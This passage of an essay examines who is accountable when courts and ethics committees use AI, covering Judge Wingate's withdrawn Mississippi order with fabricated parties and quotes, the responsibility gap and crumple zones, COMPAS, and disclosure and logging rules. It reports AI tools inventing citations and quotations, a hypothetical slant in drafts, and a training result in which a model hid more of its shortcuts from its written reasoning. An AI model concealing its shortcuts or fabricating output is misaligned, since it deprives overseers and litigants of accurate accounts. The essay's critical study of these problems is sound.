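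The percentages in the table apply only to problems that a person can notice or miss. A member who thinks a trial is too dangerous may have seen the same facts as eight colleagues who would allow it. If the tool's report rates the risks as acceptable, she may take her disagreement for a mistake and keep quiet. Making the tool better at finding problems would not prevent this, and might make her trust its verdict more.

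Training each Chat-IRB on local records would preserve some variety between institutions, although many of these systems would probably be built on the same few general models. Seah expects commercial committees to adopt the technology first because they can afford to build it. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports that critics worry such committees might put efficiency first.

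US regulators have already accepted less variety in ethical review in return for speed. Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies that run at several American sites to use a single committee. That committee's discussion may be the only independent ethical review a study gets before it begins. Its members could use an AI tool to look for missing information and overlooked risks, but see its assessment of whether those risks are acceptable only after a first vote.

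## Who is accountable for a decision made with AI

Suppose a research ethics committee relies on an AI summary when it approves a trial, and a volunteer dies. The family will want to know who is accountable, which could mean any of four things: who will give the reasons for the decision, which body has the power to reverse it, who should lose a job or pay damages, or whose fault it was.

A person can be accountable in one of these senses and not in another. A judge who honestly misreads an unclear statute must give reasons, and a higher court can overturn her, but nobody punishes her and few people would blame her. A judge who takes a bribe deserves blame and punishment even if her ruling is correct. So the usual assurance that a judge who uses AI "remains accountable" does not make clear in which senses she is accountable.

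### A withdrawn order in Mississippi

In 2025 Mississippi restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in its public schools and colleges. A teachers' union and others sued, and on 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, issued a temporary order against the state. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, this order and one by a New Jersey judge misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the cases and attributed fake quotes to defendants.

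Wingate replaced the order after three days, and on 1 August he called the mistakes clerical. In October, in reply to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, to compile public information about the case. He said an early draft was then entered on the public record without the usual checks, and he attributed this to "a lapse in human oversight".

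Several people and organisations had a part in that order. In the US federal system, they answer for it in different ways:

| Sense of accountability | Judge | Court administration | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Must justify the order to the parties | Explains its AI policy to Congress when asked | Owes the parties no explanation |
| Appeal | A higher court can overturn the order | The parties can't appeal against its guidance | An appeal doesn't reach the design of its product |
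| Discipline or liability | Generally immune from damages suits, but open to misconduct complaints and impeachment | Answers to senior judges and to Congress | Answers mainly to its customers, under contracts that usually limit what it owes |
| Moral blame | For issuing what nobody had checked | For poor training or late guidance | For overselling the tool or hiding known faults |

The parties had corrected reasons within three days, but Wingate took three months to explain how the mistakes arose. He also removed the original order from public view because he thought somebody without a lawyer might cite it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that Grassley had asked him to restore it so that the record would show what the court had done. Grassley had the better argument, since the court could have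 left the order up and marked it as withdrawn. Wingate also wrote that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because his letter includes neither the clerk's prompts nor the tool's answers.

Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that on 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction Wingate had entered against the same law and gave the case to another judge.

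Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but didn't say what it was. Grassley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that blaming a clerk or an intern helps to explain such errors but doesn't excuse the judge, just as a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. That seems right for this order, because anyone who opened the case file could have seen that it didn't mention some of the people named in the order.

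A smaller share of the blame may belong to the court administration. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had been warning courts about the risks of AI since the previous year. But its interim guidance on delegating work to AI and checking the results went out to judges on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order.

### Gaps and crumple zones

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, it may be that nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. People hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible for what a machine does if that person could foresee its behaviour and control it. But when a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers may be unable to foresee that behaviour and its operator may be unable to change it.

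The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of a system they barely controlled. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light on their panel went out, the operators believed that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

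An institution that tries to prevent a responsibility gap may declare a named person responsible for whatever the machine does. This can easily create a crumple zone, because the person is formally responsible but has no more control than before.

Wingate's order fits neither idea, because the clerk and the judge had all the control they needed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes a Los Angeles pilot of an AI clerk for judges, which a company called Learned Hand made from a combination of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a tool like this slightly favoured the government in close cases, as some tests suggest models may, accountability would be harder to assign. Every draft would be defensible, so a judge who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong and would sign every order. The company that combined the models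 might not know about the slant, and each of the three developers could blame the other two.

One reply to Matthias is that somebody still chose to use a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. Someone who keeps an excitable dog can't foresee which visitor it will bite, but is still responsible for keeping it. On this view, whoever adopted the tool is responsible for the risk. In a court-wide scheme, that would often be the administration more than the judge.

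The dog-owner argument works well for liability, since the law can make someone pay for a risk without proving that he did anything wrong, but it works less well for blame. If the administration had tested the tool thoroughly and missed a slant that no known test would have found, it would be harsh to blame the administration for the resulting injustice. Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame in some such cases, though that is also true of many injustices that don't involve machines.

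### What a judge can check

Almost every guideline on AI in courts holds the human user responsible for the output. How fair that is depends on what the user can realistically find out.

Invented cases are the easiest fault to catch, but checking for them still takes time. If a judge signs 20 orders a week, each citing 15 cases, and each citation takes five minutes to check, the checking takes 25 hours a week, so she needs her staff to do it. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft.

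A misleading summary is harder to detect. The only sure way to check a summary of a 300-page filing is to read the filing, which uses up the time the summary saved. A missing argument is harder still to detect, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. If the draft gives too little weight to one side's interests, a judge can't prove it by checking a document. The judge could run the case through the AI again with the parties reversed, but few judges have time for this, and people who receive advice from a machine don't always look for reasons to doubt it.

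For NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states in late 2025. Several compared AI to a judicial intern and said they gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer, according to Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. A judge who does this will probably notice if the model gets the law wrong. On a contested value question, though, she will be comparing the answer with her own opinion, so she won't notice if it leaves out something she has also missed.

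Training could help, but many judges haven't had any. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that in a survey of federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues, 61.1% had not been offered AI training or didn't know whether it was available. Of those offered training, 73.8% took it. If a court administration makes judges responsible for AI output without teaching them how it fails, judges can end up taking the blame for errors they weren't prepared to catch.

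A judge can fairly be held accountable for the citations in her order, for reading the parties' main arguments, and for deciding to consult a model. But it would be unfair to hold her alone accountable for a slant in the model that shows up only across thousands of cases. The court administration could look for that slant by comparing many rulings, and the developer could test for it before release, so both should be accountable for whether they checked.

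### Whether people explain themselves better than machines

Even when the judge has checked everything she can, the losing party may want to know why the decision went against him. According to Cox, an aligned explanation, which matches the reasons that actually produced a decision, helps people audit the decision and helps justify it to the person who has to live with it.

The older worry was that companies would keep their methods secret. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting, but denied taking part in it. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that a program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community. Loomis couldn't find out how COMPAS had arrived at its rating, because the developer treated the method as a trade secret. Cox quotes the state supreme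 court's acknowledgement that the developer "does not disclose how the risk scores are determined".

The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the personal information used in the score and that the trial judge had other grounds. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the method was secret, and held that a score must not determine a sentence. The warnings may make judges more sceptical, but they did not help Loomis challenge the score. He could point out a wrong date in his criminal record, but he could not show that the formula gave the date too much weight.

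A legislature could have forced the COMPAS developer to publish its formula. But the developer of a large language model can publish every number in it and still be unable to explain why it labeled a punishment cruel. Critics of AI judging conclude that, unlike machines, human judges can give the explanations that courts owe people.

Cox accepts much of what the critics say about machines but denies that judges do better. Cox sets aside the familiar replies that human minds are opaque too and that judges hide bad motives, and considers a judge who knows her own reasons and has good ones. The judge in the deserter example was 60% confident that such penalties should be left to the legislature, but she struck the law down because wrongly upholding it would be much worse than wrongly striking it down. Her opinion would probably argue that the penalty is cruel and therefore unconstitutional.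 To match her reasons, it would have to add that she thinks this argument is probably wrong. Judges don't normally write that, so a conscientious judge who deals rationally with her doubts will often publish an explanation that doesn't match her reasons.

This ingenious argument shows that critics can't simply assume judges give aligned explanations. How much it proves depends on how many judges reason this way, which nobody has measured. A judge who just follows the theory she believes in has no hidden calculation to leave out. An uncertain judge could also admit her doubts, though she would have a good reason to hesitate, because lower courts have to apply her opinion and would get little guidance from one whose author thinks it is probably mistaken.

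The dispute also changes with the kind of accountability at stake. An appeal court mostly asks whether the stated reasons support the result, so it can still properly review an unaligned opinion. Investigators deciding whether to discipline a judge, and anyone deciding whether to blame her, need to know what really happened. Investigators can question her and her clerks, read their messages and compare their accounts. They can also question a model, but its explanation may be made up on the spot. Its written reasoning isn't a reliable record either. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning raised the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned from 11.2% to 36.4%.

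### What the rules require

Official rules on AI in courts range from statutes to advice. The EU's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 574 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026) are statutes. US federal judges have interim guidance, which the Administrative Office summarized for Grassley. Judges in England and Wales have guidance last updated in October 2025 and, since October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

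In 2025, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, issued guidelines for courts, and Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, reported on AI in judicial systems. Colombia's rules began with the Constitutional Court's ruling T-323 of 2024.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Forbids or advises against | Allows | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but duties for court AI start in December 2027 | No outright ban on AI judges | AI that helps judges research and apply law, with human oversight and logs | Courts must tell people that a high-risk system helped decide about them |
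| California SB 574 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Lawyers delegating legal practice, or arbitrators delegating any part of a decision | AI assistance that lawyers verify | Required of lawyers and, for AI information outside the record, arbitrators |
| California Standard 10.80 (for judges) | In force, with a review ordered | Putting confidential material into public tools, or using AI to discriminate | Use in judicial work, with reasonable checks | Judges should consider it |
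| US federal guidance | Interim and unpublished | Delegating core judicial functions | Other uses, with independent checks | Judges should consider it |
| England and Wales | Guidance in force | Replacing judicial decisions | AI as support | Judges generally need not describe their preparatory work |
| UNESCO guidelines | Not binding | Replacing human decision makers | Assistance that people can audit and contest | Courts should be open about their use |
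| UN expert's report | Not binding | Replacing human judges | Carefully assessed uses under the judiciary's control | Urges transparency |
| Colombia, T-323 | In force, with national guidance since December 2024 | Replacing a judge's own reasoning | Support for the judge, with checks | Judges must say that they used AI and how |

Most of the rules forbid letting AI take over the decision, but they give much less guidance on how to tell when it has. If a judge reads an AI draft, finds it persuasive and signs it, whether she has broken most of these rules depends on how strictly they are read.

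In the EU's AI Act, the statement that a human must make the final decision is in the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. The binding part classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges interpret facts and law or apply law to a case. An exemption for some preparatory tasks might cover tools that summarize briefs. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for systems used in courts.

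A judge who uses an ordinary chatbot may fall outside these duties, because its maker didn't intend it for judging. But under the Act, someone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the maker's legal duties. A court that adopted a chatbot for legal analysis might therefore become responsible for the chatbot's design, which few courts would be equipped to handle.

In June 2026, California's bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. By the committee's hearing on 1 July, amendments had replaced this requirement with a review of Standard 10.80 every two years. The final law requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit the standard publicly but sets no timetable. The legislature also dropped a clause that would have made arbitrators take responsibility for all aspects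 of an award, however they had used AI.

The resulting disclosure rules are stricter for lawyers and arbitrators than for judges. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027. From then, a California lawyer must tell the court about generative AI in every document she submits. An arbitrator must tell the parties before relying on AI information from outside the record and, where practical, let them comment. A judge need only consider whether to disclose her own use. Although judges don't reveal which paragraphs their clerks wrote, which is one defense of the lighter rule, they should if anything have to disclose more about AI, because a defendant can't choose another judge, while companies in arbitration can usually choose another arbitrator.

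Federal rules are still unsettled. The interim guidance urges "extreme caution" when judges use AI on novel legal questions, where values often matter most. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, reports that the task force behind the guidance has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and may present more work within the next year. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving a prominent rulemaking project amid worries about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

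Colombia's ruling reviewed a January 2023 judgment by a judge in Cartagena, who ruled that a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's therapies without charging the family fees. His judgment included the questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers. The Constitutional Court found no violation of the right to a fair process, because he had reached his own reasoned decision before he used ChatGPT. It also set out principles for other judges, including transparency and human control, and told the judiciary's governing council to write national guidance. The judge's openness made the court's review much easier, whereas the parties in Mississippi had only the mistakes as evidence.

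### Disclosure, logs, first drafts and bans

The best way to ensure that a judge has reasons of her own is for her to write down how she is inclined to rule, and why, before opening the tool. A paragraph would usually be enough. If she changed her mind after consulting the model, she could then say what had changed it. Wingate's new second-clerk review is good at catching false citations, but it can't ensure that the judge has her own reasons, because the second clerk starts from a finished draft.

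To appeal, the losing side needs specific disclosure of how the court used AI. A statement such as "The court used AI in preparing this ruling" would leave a litigant roughly where Loomis was, knowing that a machine had played a part but unable to challenge what it did. The litigant needs to see the court's question and the model's output, which the Cartagena judge's readers could see and readers of *Ross v. United States* could partly see. Courts could also adopt SB 574's rule for arbitration and let the litigant respond before the ruling. Judges shouldn't have to disclose that they used a model only to correct punctuation.

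Avery's experiments suggest that people may respect a ruling less when they know AI helped to write it. Judges therefore have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, and if disclosure is voluntary, they will probably not disclose it in the cases that matter most.

Investigators considering discipline need logs that record the prompts, the answers and the version of the model. Without logs, they must rely on the memories of people whose jobs may be at risk. A log also makes a clerk less likely to take all the blame if she asked a careful question and the tool invented a quotation. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short. The appeals court in the Mississippi case acted fifteen months after Wingate's first order, and by then a court that kept only the minimum could have deleted its logs.

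Judges may object that logs of their AI use expose their private thinking, and a judge who expects strangers to read her prompts may not ask a model to attack her own view. The court could keep the logs sealed and open them only for an appeal or a misconduct inquiry with good grounds. Some judges would still be more guarded, which would make AI less useful to them as a critic.

The New Jersey case shows the weakness of banning AI. An intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT on an opinion that Neals later withdrew. FedScoop quotes his explanation that the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against both chambers policy and the law school's rules. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals responded to the failure of these two prohibitions by banning his staff from using AI in research and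 drafting, which dismayed judges and professors who think courts would gain more by learning to use it. A ban makes it clear who broke the rules, but it doesn't help anyone discover the violation and may encourage staff to hide what they are doing.

The case for a narrower ban is stronger. A court could forbid judges and staff from asking a model which side should win on a contested value question, while letting them ask for objections, missing arguments or errors. People could get round the ban by wording their requests carefully, but the court could check a log of what they typed. A rule against "delegating" a decision would be harder to check because it depends on how the judge reasoned.

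These measures don't settle who is to blame for a slant that no individual judge could have seen. To address such a slant, courts would have to test the tool regularly on many cases, with the parties reversed, and publish the results. Developers would have to report known leanings and announce changes to the model. If neither had done so, a judge who wrote her own first draft and checked what she could could reasonably deny that the injustice was her fault.
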